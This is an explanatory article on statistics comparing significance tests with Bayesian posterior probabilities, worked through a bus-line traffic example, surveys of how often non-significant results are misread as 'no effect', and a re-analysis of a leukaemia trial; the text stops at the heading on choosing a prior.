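# How Lay Readers Interpret Non-Significant Results: Significance Tests and Bayesian Probabilities Compared

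## What a p-value and a posterior probability say about the same estimate

A statistical study of a policy, a drug or a teaching method produces an estimate of the effect and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Researchers usually report the uncertainty either by running a significance test and stating whether the result is "statistically significant", or by doing a Bayesian analysis and stating a probability, such as an 87% probability that the policy works. Both reports can describe the same data, but in survey experiments people have made different choices depending on which one they read. One explanation is that many of them take "not significant" to mean "no effect". The difference in their choices is puzzling only to the extent that the two reports carry the same information, so judging this explanation first requires some statistics.

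Suppose researchers estimate that a new bus line would reduce traffic jams by 8%. (The figures come from a survey scenario in Suzuki (2021), *Which Type of Statistical Uncertainty Helps Evidence-Based Policymaking?*) Another study of the same bus line would have given a somewhat different estimate, and the standard error measures how much such estimates vary from study to study. We consider two possible standard errors for the 8% estimate: 3.5 percentage points, which would make it fairly precise, and 7 points, which would make it noisy. In both cases, we assume that estimates from repeated studies follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true effect.

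### The significance test

A significance test is used to decide whether to reject a null hypothesis, here that the bus line's true effect on traffic jams is exactly zero. If that were so, estimates from repeated studies would scatter around zero. With a standard error of 7, an estimate of 8 lies 8/7 = 1.14 standard errors from zero, and about 25% of the area under a normal curve lies at least that far from the centre, counting both sides. This 25% is the p-value, which is the probability of data at least as far from the null hypothesis as those observed, if that hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model were true. The precise estimate lies 8/3.5 = 2.29 standard errors from zero, and its p-value is about 0.02. These p-values are two-sided because they include both large reductions and large increases. A one-sided p-value includes only the direction in which the estimate fell, and here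 it is half as large.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05 and non-significant otherwise. So the precise estimate is significant and the noisy one is not, although the best single guess is 8% in both cases. The convention goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who found it "convenient" to draw the line at about two standard errors, as Wagenmakers and Ly (2022) recount in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*.

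The p-value of 0.25 does not mean there is a 25% probability that the bus line has no effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this error first among 25 misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Computing a p-value requires assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so the result cannot also be the probability that it is true. The computation also depends on the rest of the model, including the assumption that nobody picked this analysis out of several because of its p-value. A large p-value means only that the data would not be unusual if all these assumptions held, and the same data would not be unusual under many other hypotheses either. For the noisy estimate, a test of the hypothesis that the true effect is a 16% reduction also gives p = 0.25, because 16 is as far from the estimate of 8 as zero is. A test of an 8% reduction gives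 p = 1, so that hypothesis fits the data better than the hypothesis of no effect.

A 95% confidence interval contains every effect size that such a test would not reject at the 0.05 level. It runs from 1.1% to 14.9% for the precise estimate, and from −5.7% (a worsening of traffic jams) to 21.7% for the noisy one.

### From the p-value to the probability of a reduction

A policymaker would probably rather know how likely the bus line is to reduce traffic jams, given the data. Calculating this probability also requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible effect sizes before the data are seen. To combine the prior with the data using Bayes' theorem, we multiply the prior weight of each possible effect size by how probable the observed estimate would be if that were the true effect, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior distribution.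 A posterior probability is the share of this distribution in a stated range, such as all effects above zero.

The simplest choice is a flat prior, which favours no effect size over another. Write x for the estimate, s for its standard error and θ for the true effect. Under the normal model, the probability density of the estimate is proportional to

exp(−(x − θ)² / 2s²).

The formula depends only on the distance between x and θ, so swapping them doesn't change its value. It describes a bell curve of possible estimates around the true effect when θ is fixed, and a bell curve of possible true effects around the estimate when x is fixed at 8. Multiplying by a flat prior doesn't change the curve's shape, so the posterior distribution is normal with mean 8 and standard deviation s.

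The probability of a reduction is the area of this curve above zero, which equals Φ(x/s), where Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard normal curve below z. That gives Φ(1.14) = 87% for the noisy estimate and Φ(2.29) = 99% for the precise one. The two-sided p-value for a positive estimate is 2 × (1 − Φ(x/s)). Rearranging gives the conversion rule:

probability of a positive effect = 1 − p/2.

For the noisy estimate, the posterior probability that the effect is above zero is 1 − 0.25/2, or about 0.87. A statistician finds the p-value by centring the curve on zero and measuring the tail beyond 8, and finds the posterior probability by centring the same curve on 8 and measuring the tail below zero. The two tails have the same area. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) derives the same equality for the difference between two group averages. The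 idea is older than modern significance testing. Greenland and Poole (2013), in a review for epidemiologists, found it in writers before Fisher, including William Gosset, who invented the t-test.

Subtracting the whole p-value from 1, instead of half of it, gives 75% for the noisy estimate, which is the probability under a flat prior that the true reduction lies between 0% and 16%. As Greenland and Poole explain, the two-sided p-value is then the probability that the estimate lies closer to zero than to the true effect, which here means a true reduction below 0% or above 16%.

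These probabilities change smoothly across the significance threshold. For a positive estimate, p = 0.049 corresponds to a 97.55% probability of a reduction and p = 0.051 to 97.45%. The result changes from "significant" to "not significant", but the probability falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. Psychologists call a sharp drop in a reader's confidence at such a threshold a cliff effect.

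### The probability of a particular range

"The probability that the estimate is right" can mean several things. In Suzuki's scenario, it can mean the probability that the true reduction is within the forecast range of 1% to 15%. Each end of that range is 7 percentage points from the estimate of 8%, which is two standard errors for the precise estimate and one for the noisy estimate. With a flat prior and normally distributed errors, the probability is therefore about 95% for the precise estimate and 68% for the noisy one.

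For the noisy estimate, the probability that the bus line reduces traffic jams by 1% to 15% is 68%, well below the 87% probability that it reduces them at all. The difference consists of a 16% probability that the reduction exceeds 15% and a 3% probability that it is between zero and 1%. The other 13% is the probability that the bus line makes traffic jams worse. A reader who took 68% for the chance that the bus line helps at all would be far too pessimistic, because they would be counting the best outcomes as failures.

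### What a sceptical prior does

The conversion rule depends on the flat prior, which is often hard to believe. A flat prior gives a 70% reduction in traffic jams the same weight as a 2% reduction, though few people would expect one bus line to reduce jams by 70%. Greenland and Poole call such priors "contextually absurd" in most applications. For a licensed cancer drug, a flat prior makes near-total prevention of death and near-certain death as credible as no difference from the standard treatment. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) similarly criticizes giving every response rate between 0% and 100% the same prior weight in both arms of a trial. That prior implies treatment effects with a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points, when typical effects are within 15 points.

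If an estimate is one standard error above zero, a flat prior gives an 84% probability that the true effect is positive. But if there were no effect, about a third of studies would produce an estimate at least that far from zero, in either direction.

A sceptical prior is centred on zero and gives more weight to small effects than to large ones. For example, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 7 gives the effect about a two-in-three chance of lying within 7 points of zero before the study. When the prior and the data are both normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, and each weight is 1 divided by the corresponding variance. For the noisy estimate, both variances are 49, so the weights are equal and the posterior mean is 4, halfway between 0 and 8. The posterior variance is 1/(1/49 + 1/49) = 24.5, so the standard deviation is 4.95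 and the probability of a reduction is Φ(4/4.95), or about 79%. The precise estimate gets four times the prior's weight, so its posterior mean is 6.4 and the probability of a reduction is 98%.

Other degrees of scepticism give other answers:

| Prior for the effect | Probability of a reduction, precise estimate | Probability of a reduction, noisy estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 99% | 87% |
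| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 14 | 99% | 85% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 7 | 98% | 79% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 3.5 | 95% | 70% |

Greenland and Poole show that for any prior that is symmetric around zero and has its single peak there, half the two-sided p-value is approximately the lowest possible probability that the estimate has the wrong sign. So 87% is a ceiling on the probability that the sign is right for anyone who starts out neutral about the direction of the effect. Someone with prior reason to think that bus lines ease traffic could go higher. With a normal prior centered on zero, the posterior probability is close to the ceiling once the prior's standard deviation is more than twice the standard error. Greenland and Poole defend the flat-prior figure only as a summary of what the data contribute before anyone adds outside knowledge. That seems reasonable,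 but it makes 87% a poor figure to give a policymaker as the final probability.

Even the sceptic whose prior has a standard deviation of 7 ends up with odds of nearly four to one that the bus line helps. The expected benefit has changed more, falling by half.

### The probability of exactly zero

None of these calculations gives a probability that the bus line has no effect. With a continuous posterior distribution, probability is area under a curve, and a single point has no area. For the noisy estimate and a flat prior, the probability that the true effect lies within 1 point of zero is about 6%. It falls to 0.6% within a tenth of a point and 0.06% within a hundredth, and the probability of an effect of exactly zero is zero. That would be true for any data, because a continuous prior gives zero probability to an effect of exactly zero. For data to be able to support "no effect", an analyst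 has to change either the claim or the prior.

Changing the claim means reading "no effect" as "an effect too small to matter". If a change of less than 1 point either way counts as negligible, the probability of a negligible effect given the noisy estimate is 6% under the flat prior and 12% under the sceptical prior with standard deviation 7. The counterpart in significance testing is the equivalence test, which tests whether an effect lies within bounds set in advance for what counts as negligible. The noisy estimate would be far from passing one, because its confidence interval extends to a 22% reduction.

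Changing the prior means giving exactly zero a probability of its own. Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist who developed this method in the 1930s, would typically put half the prior probability on zero and spread the other half over non-zero effects. The analyst then computes a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and applies the rule

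posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

Suppose that the non-zero effects follow the sceptical prior with standard deviation 7. Under the null hypothesis, estimates with a standard error of 7 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 7. Under the alternative, the effect also varies, so the standard deviation of the estimates rises to √(49 + 49) = 9.9. The two distributions have almost the same density at an estimate of 8, and the Bayes factor for an effect over no effect is 0.98. Wagenmakers and Ly interpret a value near 1 as meaning that the data cannot discriminate between the hypotheses, which they distinguish from evidence that an effect is absent. A p-value cannot separate these two cases because it cannot quantify support for the null hypothesis, as *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) points out.

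With even prior odds, the noisy estimate therefore barely changes the probability that the effect is exactly zero, which is now just over 50%. The probability of a reduction is 39%, and that of an increase is 10%. The probability of a reduction was 79% with the same data and the same spread of non-zero effects but no lump of prior probability at zero, so the lump accounts for all of the difference. In the passage that Wagenmakers and Ly quote, Jeffreys says that the tail area is the probability of the wrong sign "provided that there is no question whether the difference is zero".

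Whether it makes sense to ask if an effect is exactly zero depends on the subject. Greenland and Poole object that putting 50% of the prior probability on zero amounts to an even bet that decisive information already proves the null hypothesis, which might suit a physical law but seldom suits research on populations. Jeffreys thought that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes the more complicated hypothesis, and that science progresses better by keeping the simple one until the data count against it. Wagenmakers and Ly add that a narrow peak around zero can replace the exact point, which answers the objection that no effect is ever exactly zero. For a bus line, putting so much probability on exactly zero looks hard to justify because a new service will change somebody's journey, but a peak near zero is easier to defend.

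Readers can also misread a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect to mean that the effect is probably real. The Bayes factor equals the posterior odds only when the prior odds are even. *Bayesian statistics*, a chapter in Lakens's online textbook, gives the example of telepathy. Someone almost certain that telepathy does not exist should become slightly less certain after a study with a large Bayes factor in its favour, but should still disbelieve in it.

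The spread of the prior also affects the Bayes factor much more than it affects the probability of a reduction. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) describes cases in which changing the spread switches the hypothesis that the data favour, and the precise estimate is such a case. When the prior for non-zero effects has a standard deviation of 7, the Bayes factor is 3.6 in favour of an effect, but with a standard deviation of 70 it is 0.68, which favours the null hypothesis. The wider prior puts most of its weight on enormous effects that the data contradict, and these bad predictions count against the alternative hypothesis. If the prior has no lump at zero, the same change moves the probability of a reduction only from 98% to 99%. This is why a flat prior can be used to estimate the direction of an effect but not to test whether the effect exists.

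### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

Confidence intervals raise the same problem of interpretation as p-values. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated studies, and the 95% describes that procedure rather than any single interval. Jerzy Neyman, who invented the method, asked whether one could say, after drawing the sample, that the true value had that probability of lying between the computed limits. "The answer is obviously in the negative", he wrote, in a passage that Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) quote in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*.

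A 95% Bayesian credible interval contains 95% of the posterior distribution, so given the prior and the model, the true effect lies inside it with 95% probability. Neyman ruled out this statement for confidence intervals. For a normal estimate and a flat prior, the two intervals have the same endpoints, which are −5.7% and 21.7% for the noisy estimate. Under the sceptical prior with standard deviation 7, the credible interval becomes −5.7% to 13.7%, while the confidence interval does not change.

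The two intervals match in simple cases like this one, but not in general. Morey and colleagues give a counterexample with a lost submarine 10 metres long, whose rescue hatch is at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and rescuers use them to locate the hatch. One valid 50% confidence procedure takes the point midway between the bubbles and adds about 1.5 metres on each side. If the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends, so the hatch is within half a metre of the midpoint and the "50%" interval is certain to contain it. If they surface half a metre apart, intervals made this way contain the hatch only 31% of the time. The procedure's intervals contain the hatch half the time overall, but 50% is the wrong degree of certainty in both of these cases.

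Nearly everyone reads the ordinary normal confidence interval as a credible interval. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, suggests treating this reading as an assumption that the prior is close to flat over the relevant range, rather than as a blunder. The assumption is doubtful where there is reason to expect an effect very close to zero, and Stephens notes the irony that people tend to run significance tests in these situations.

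### The two framings

A significance framing reports whether a result is "significant" or "not significant", with or without the p-value or interval behind it. For the noisy estimate, it might read, "The estimated reduction is 8%, but the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.25)." A Bayesian framing reports a posterior probability for a statement about the effect, such as "There is an 87% probability that the bus line would reduce traffic jams."

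The Bayesian sentence could just as correctly have contained 79%, under the sceptical prior, or 68%, if the statement were that the reduction lies between 1% and 15%. The figure's meaning depends on both the statement and the prior, and a short report for lay readers may leave the prior out. A report that says only "not significant" leaves out the p-value. With it, readers could in principle get the 87% by halving the p-value and subtracting the result from 1, provided that they knew this rule and accepted a flat prior. They cannot do this from the words alone, because "not significant" covers every p-value from 0.05 to 1 and so, for a positive estimate, every probability of a reduction from 97.5% down to 50%.

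## How often "not significant" is read as "no effect"

A study can return a non-significant result because the policy has no effect worth caring about, or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect a real effect. A reader who takes "not significant" to mean "no effect" is assuming the first explanation. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, count this among the most widespread and problematic misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Greenland (2026), in *Reforming Statistics*, traces published warnings against it back at least to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1906.

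### Statistical power

A non-significant result is stronger evidence against an effect when the study had more power to detect that effect. Power is the probability that a study would produce a significant result if the true effect had a particular size. It is higher for larger effects and for studies with more data.

Suppose the bus line truly reduces traffic jams by 8%, and researchers estimate this effect with a standard error of 7 percentage points. Their result will be significant only if the estimate is at least 1.96 × 7 = 13.7 points from zero. The chance of that, called the study's power, is 21%, so about four out of five such studies would report a non-significant result even though the bus line works.

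If the bus line had no effect, 95% of studies would report a non-significant result. Such a result is therefore only 0.95/0.79 = 1.2 times as probable under no effect as under an 8% reduction. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely, and who learned only that the result was not significant, should raise their probability of no effect from 50% to about 55%.

Four times as much data would cut the standard error to 3.5 and raise the power to 63%. A non-significant result would then move the same reader to 72%. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which for this effect takes about six times as much data as the noisy study. At that power, a non-significant result would move the reader to 83%.

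An estimate can favour an effect even when the result is "not significant". If the noisy study estimates a reduction of 8%, as in the earlier example, that estimate is 1.9 times as probable if the true reduction is 8% as it is if there is no effect. So a reader choosing between these two possibilities should lean towards the bus line working after seeing the estimate, but slightly towards it not working after seeing only the words "not significant".

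Kühberger, Fritz and colleagues (2015), in *The significance fallacy in inferential statistics*, give an example of low power from ecology. Researchers used to mark individual frogs by clipping off certain combinations of toes, and some studies had found no significant effect on survival. Two ecologists reanalysed the evidence and found that each clipped toe lowered the survival rate by 6% to 18%, an effect the original samples had been too small to show.

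A result can also narrowly miss significance. Greenland discusses a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA* on antidepressant use during pregnancy and autism in children. After one method of adjusting for other differences between exposed and unexposed children, the rate of autism was 1.61 times as high in the exposed group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.997 to 2.59. The interval just included 1, which would mean no difference, so the p-value was 0.0505. The paper concluded that exposure "was not associated" with autism, although the same researchers' meta-analysis of six studies had found a ratio of 1.7 with an interval from 1.1 to 2.6. The association may not be causal, since women who take antidepressants differ from other women in many ways. But the new result agreed closely with the earlier one and was not evidence that the association was absent.

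### When a non-significant result does count against an effect

Non-significant results can be informative. In the approach to testing that Jerzy Neyman developed with Egon Pearson, researchers specify both a null hypothesis and an alternative in advance, and collect enough data to have high power against the alternative. As *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) explains, if they then fail to reject the null hypothesis, they decide to act as if it were true. The decision may be wrong in any single case, but the researchers know how often such decisions would be wrong over many studies.

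The economist Alberto Abadie goes further in *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics* (2020), arguing that a non-significant result can be more informative than a significant one. His argument is about how much a reader should learn from the verdict alone. By Bayes' theorem, a reader who hears "significant" should multiply the prior weight of each possible effect size by the study's power at that size. A reader who hears "not significant" should multiply it by one minus the power:

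posterior weight of θ ∝ prior weight of θ × (1 − power at θ).

In a very large study, the power is close to 1 for every effect except those near zero. A reader who hears that the result was "significant" therefore learns little about the size of the effect, because almost any effect would have produced that result. If the result was "not significant", the effect is very probably near zero.

In the bus line example, the sceptical prior with standard deviation 7 gives a 33% probability that the true effect is within 3 points of zero. The table compares the noisy study with one that has 49 times as much data and therefore a standard error of 1.

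| Study | Chance of a non-significant result | Probability of an effect within 3 points of zero, after "significant" | The same, after "not significant" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error 7 | 83% | 11% | 38% |
| Standard error 1 | 22% | 16% | 96% |

A "not significant" verdict from the noisy study barely changes the 33%, but the same verdict from the large study raises it to 96%. In each study, the less expected verdict is more informative.

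Abadie is writing about fields like economics, where datasets are often large and there is rarely much reason to think that an effect is exactly zero. Even there, a non-significant result supports only the conclusion that the effect is "close to zero". A reader also needs to know how precise the study was, and a report that says only "not significant" leaves this out.

### Counts in published articles

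The largest recent attempt to measure the misreading in one field is by Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*. They collected 599 articles from ten psychology journals, published in 2009, 2015 and 2021, that mentioned at least one of their own non-significant results in the discussion section. From each article they took the passage that best revealed how the authors understood such a result, and coders sorted these passages into three groups:

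- No misreading: the authors wrote that an effect was non-significant, or that they did not find one.
- A misreading about the sample: "There was no difference between participants in the intervention group and the control group."
- A misreading about the population: "Men do not have more self-control than women."

Murphy and colleagues estimate that 81% of articles that discuss a non-significant result misread it in one of these two ways (95% confidence interval 76% to 85%). For misreadings about the population, the estimate is 58% (54% to 62%). Only about 5% of articles discussed in any detail the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. The overall rate was 82% in 2009 and 78% in 2021, but the data are too uncertain to show whether practice improved.

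These figures depend on some difficult judgements. Two coders working independently agreed 79% of the time on whether a passage contained a misreading, but only 58% of the time on which of the three groups it belonged to. The two lead authors settled the disagreements, and decided that "X did not predict Y" would generally count as a misreading while "we did not find an effect" would not. When an article contained both a correct and an incorrect statement, the researchers very often picked the incorrect one as more revealing. The 81% is therefore closer to the share of articles that make the error somewhere in the discussion than to the share of statements that are wrong.

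In *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, Aczel, Palfi and colleagues (2018) counted statements instead of articles. They screened 412 abstracts from three prominent psychology journals in 2015 and found 137 statements that either denied an effect or reported a non-significant result. Of these, they classed 72% as misreadings (23% about the population and 48% about the sample) and 18% as correct. The remaining 10% rested on Bayes factors.

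Two older surveys found lower rates. A 2006 study by Hoekstra and colleagues examined articles in *Psychonomic Bulletin & Review*. Murphy and colleagues report that it covered 242 articles from 2002 to 2004 and found a rate of 63%, while Aczel and colleagues give the rate as 60%. A survey of the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that sampled five years between 1940 and 1999 found 38%. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane's 2019 *Nature* comment, *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, pooled earlier surveys covering 791 articles in five journals and put the rate at around half. The pooled surveys included Hoekstra's, so the pooled rate is not independent of Hoekstra's.

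### Why the rates differ

Murphy and colleagues argue that earlier surveys underestimated the problem, partly because they looked only at abstracts or did not count softer wording such as "the groups were similar". These differences explain less than they seem to, since only about 7% of the articles in Murphy's study had nothing but soft wording. Murphy's study also left out articles with Bayesian analyses, whereas Aczel's 72% includes Bayesian statements in the total. Of the 123 statements that remain in Aczel's survey when the Bayesian ones are removed, 98 (80%) were misreadings, almost the same as Murphy's 81%.

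The two studies differ much more on claims about the population. Excluding the Bayesian statements raises Aczel's figure only to 26%, compared with 58% in Murphy's study. This difference is not surprising, because researchers use discussion sections to say what their results mean for people in general. Murphy's coders also found it hard to tell the two kinds of misreading apart, which may have contributed to the difference.

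Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined how 283 articles reported non-significant results. They classed the wording as "no effect" in 41% of results sections, 64% of abstracts and 84% of the 44 titles that mentioned such a result. The criteria for titles differed slightly from those for results sections, but the pattern makes sense because abstracts and titles have less room for qualifications. Unlike Murphy's team, who did not count "We did not find a difference" as a misreading, Farrar and colleagues coded it as "no effect".

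Something similar can happen when one paper cites another. Tomek, quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026), says that "we did not detect a significant difference" often becomes "there was no difference" when later papers summarize the result. People outside research usually learn about a study from this kind of summary.

### Loose wording or a real mistake

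A researcher who writes "there was no difference between the groups" may know that the test only failed to find one. Farrar and colleagues take this possibility seriously, pointing out that Neyman himself used "accept" as shorthand for not rejecting a null hypothesis. If scientists treat "no difference (p > 0.05)" as another way of writing "no statistically significant difference", the only fault is imprecise language. A reader commenting on the Times Higher Education article made the same objection, arguing that scientists are trained to interpret the statistics for themselves, however a paper words them. Tomek replied that people often read shallowly, and that a clumsy shortcut becomes a real problem after a few rounds of citation.

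The objection is strongest for misreadings about the sample, which make up two thirds of the errors in Aczel's count. Taken literally, "there was no difference" is nearly always false, because two groups almost never have exactly the same average. The researchers had the averages in front of them, so they probably meant something else. A general claim like "men do not have more self-control than women" is harder to excuse as shorthand. Murphy and colleagues warn that their percentages measure how articles are worded, not what researchers believe, since some researchers may know that "no effect" is inaccurate and write it because everyone in their field does.

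None of the 599 articles in Murphy's sample specified the smallest effect that would matter. "No effect" may be shorthand for "no effect large enough to matter", but readers could not have checked that claim without knowing the smallest effect that would count.

Aczel and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for 63 of the non-significant tests in their sample. With a standard default prior, all 63 results favoured the null hypothesis, but only two did so by a factor of more than 10, the usual mark of strong evidence, and both came from studies with more than 300 participants. Another 45 favoured it by a factor of between 3 and 10. The share of results that reached a factor of 3 was 75% with the default prior, 44% with a second and 25% with a third. So these results often favoured no effect, but seldom strongly enough to justify a flat statement that there was none.

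### Readers without research training

All of these counts concern what researchers write. They show that lay readers often encounter "no effect" where the analysis found only a non-significant result, but not how those readers would interpret the words "not significant" by themselves. There is much less evidence on that question.

Tromovitch (2015), in *The Lay Public’s Misinterpretation of the Meaning of ‘Significant’*, surveyed American adults aged 18 to 59 whose first language was English. Each person answered one of three questions about what scientists mean when they call a finding significant. Of the 1,103 answers analysed, 5.8% were correct. The standard was fairly generous: an answer counted as correct if it said that the finding differs from what one would expect by chance.

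| Question | Answers | Correct | "Large" or "important" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the meaning of "significant" from a list | 611 | 8.5% | 50.6% |
| Define "statistically significant" | 250 | 4.0% | 42.4% |
| Define "significant" as scientists use it | 242 | 0.8% | 62.8% |

People who picked from the list did worse than random guessing, which would have given about 17% correct answers. The everyday meaning of "significant" led many of them to the wrong answer, so not knowing the term doesn't fully explain their errors. Adding "statistically" helped a little, but most people still got it wrong.

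Tromovitch asked people to define "significant" but never "not significant". If many people take "significant" to mean large or important, they would naturally take "not significant" to mean small or unimportant, which is a different mistake from reading it as "no effect". Someone who made this mistake would think that an 8% reduction in traffic jams was real but too small to bother with. That person might reject the bus line just as readily as someone who thought it did nothing, so a choice against the bus line would not show which mistake the person had made. Tromovitch also asked for the definition in the abstract, and people shown an actual estimate might reason differently.

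Kühberger's team asked about both labels, but their participants were 214 psychology students in Salzburg who had already taken three statistics courses. The students read short descriptions of two published experiments, one testing whether holding a warm drink makes people feel closer to another person and the other testing whether stepping backwards improves mental control. Each student read that one result was significant and the other was not, with the labels swapped for some students. They then guessed the numbers in the original papers, including the sample size and Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation).

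| Median guess | Labelled "significant" | Labelled "non-significant" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm drink: Cohen's d | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Warm drink: sample size | 76 | 50 |
| Stepping backwards: Cohen's d | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Stepping backwards: sample size | 60 | 50 |

The label changed the students' guesses about the effect much more than their guesses about the sample size. They seem to have attributed a non-significant result mainly to a small effect and not to a small study, though readers need to keep the second possibility in mind when power is low. But Kühberger and colleagues conclude that people "do not nullify, they rather minimize". Only 6% of students in the warm-drink experiment and 3% in the other guessed an effect of exactly zero for the non-significant version, while about 60% guessed a very small effect (d below 0.30).

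Even the minimizing is not clearly an error. The students were guessing what the papers had reported, and among studies of similar size, non-significant results come with smaller estimates. In an experiment with 50 people in two equal groups, a d of 0.30 gives a p-value of about 0.3 and a d of 0.20 gives about 0.5, so the typical guesses are consistent with the label. It would be a mistake to assume that the true effect is as small as the reported one, or smaller, but the students did not have to say anything about the true effect. The researchers also dropped about four in ten students from each analysis, many of them because their guesses at the p-value were impossible or contradicted the label, so the results come from students who understood the terms better than average.

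An official source has taught some lay readers this misreading. Around 2015, an online glossary from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, explained statistical significance with an example about people who had dementia with agitation. Blood pressure problems were slightly less common among those who took Drug A than among those who took Drug B, with p = 0.2. The glossary concluded that "the two drugs probably did not differ in causing blood pressure problems".

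This does not follow even from the glossary's definition, which wrongly treated the p-value as the probability that an observed effect is due to chance. Under that definition, p = 0.2 would mean an 80% probability that the difference was not due to chance, so the drugs probably did differ. The conversion rule for a flat prior gives a 90% probability that Drug A causes fewer blood pressure problems than Drug B.

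## The case for giving lay readers a probability

If "not significant" leads people to think that a treatment has no effect, researchers could drop the verdict and report the probability that the treatment works. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Readers want to know whether the treatment works.
2. A posterior probability is an answer to that question, and a p-value is not.
3. People already use probabilities in everyday life, for example in weather forecasts.
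4. So lay readers should misread a probability less often than they misread a significance test.

In the medical journal *JAMA* in March 2026, the statisticians Jack Lee, Frank Harrell, Lisa LaVange and David Spiegelhalter argued that a p-value replaces the question of whether a treatment works with the question of whether the data would be unlikely if it did not. A Bayesian analysis, they wrote, "provides a direct answer" to the original question by giving the probability of benefit. Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues (2026) quote the central passage in *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results*.

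In *Why Bayes for Clinical Trials?*, Harrell (2019) asked an audience of trial statisticians whether they would rather know the chance of claiming that a treatment works when it has no effect, or the chance that it works. Researchers fix the chance of a false claim when they choose a significance threshold, before they have data, so it gives no information about the treatment they are testing.

The claim about what the two numbers mean follows mathematically from their definitions, if one accepts the prior and the model. But a flat-prior probability of benefit adds no evidence beyond the p-value and the direction of the estimate, because it can be calculated from them. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (2026), likewise call a Bayesian analysis with a noninformative prior "functionally similar" to a traditional one. The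 case for giving lay readers the flat-prior probability therefore depends on how they interpret it.

The comparison with weather forecasts comes from Suzuki (2020), in *Presenting the Probabilities of Different Effect Sizes*. Suzuki cites behavioural research in which people understood uncertainty better from numbers than from verbal labels. Much of that research is about predictions, and it may not apply as well to treatment effects, because people can check predictions against what happens. Someone who hears that there is a 70% chance of rain knows by the evening whether it rained, and after many such forecasts has a sense of how often it rains after a 70% forecast. Nobody gets that feedback on an 87% probability that a bus line reduces traffic jams, because traffic changes for many other reasons too.

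Researchers need to ask readers whether they mainly want to know if a treatment works, and test whether they would misread a probability less often than the result of a significance test.

Suzuki also argues that labeling results "significant" or "not significant" makes people miss opportunities. A policymaker who reads "not significant" as "no effect" may turn down a cheap treatment they would have tried had they known it had a 94% probability of working. Suzuki wants researchers to supply the probabilities and let the people making the decision set the threshold, since they know how a mistake would affect them.

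### Non-significant trials restated as probabilities

Efthimiou and colleagues re-analysed 130 clinical trials published in six leading medical journals in 2021 to see how often the two kinds of report would give different impressions. The trials had 169 primary outcomes (the main results a trial is designed to measure), all of them non-significant. The researchers combined each published estimate and its standard error with an uninformative prior, which works much like a flat one. For 26 outcomes (15%), the probability that the new treatment was better than the control was above 90%, and for 12 of these it was above 95%.

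Under the conversion rule for a flat prior, the probability of benefit is above 90% when the estimate favours the treatment and the p-value is below 0.20. The 26 outcomes are therefore roughly those that favoured the treatment with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.20.

Even if none of the treatments did anything, about 8% of the 169 non-significant outcomes, or 13, would fall in this range by chance. Efthimiou and colleagues found 26, twice as many. This suggests that some of the treatments do help, but it would be wrong to regard all 26 as effective treatments that a significance test had missed.

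Efthimiou and colleagues write that clinicians and patients find probabilities more intuitive than significance statements, but they did not test this claim with readers. They suggest a future trial could randomly assign clinicians and patients to different ways of presenting the same results.

### A leukaemia trial worked through

One of the 26 outcomes is disease-free survival in a trial of children, adolescents and young adults whose leukaemia had returned for the first time. Some of them received two cycles of the antibody drug blinatumomab in place of chemotherapy. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of relapse or death in the blinatumomab group divided by the rate in the chemotherapy group, was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.03). The estimated rate was therefore 30% lower with blinatumomab, but the result narrowly missed significance because the interval just includes 1.

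The probability of benefit can be worked out from these three numbers. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because halving and doubling a rate are then equally far from no effect, and the estimate is approximately normal. The logarithm of 0.70 is −0.357. A 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide, so the standard error is

(ln 1.03 − ln 0.47) / 3.92 = 0.200.

The estimate favors blinatumomab by 1.78 standard errors (0.357/0.200). With a flat prior, the probability that blinatumomab is better than chemotherapy is Φ(1.78), or 96%.

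The same method gives the probability that the drug lowers the rate by at least 20%, which means a hazard ratio below 0.80. The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223, and the estimate is 0.134 below that, or 0.67 standard errors. The probability is therefore Φ(0.67), or about 75%. Efthimiou and colleagues report 74%, and rounding in the published figures could explain the difference.

The trial report concluded that blinatumomab "did not result in a statistically significant difference in disease-free survival". That is correct, and the report did not claim that the drug had no effect. But a doctor who read the sentence that way would dismiss a treatment that, under a flat prior, has odds of about 25 to 1 of being better. Efthimiou and colleagues worry that patients could miss out on useful treatments because of such misreadings.

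### The choice of prior

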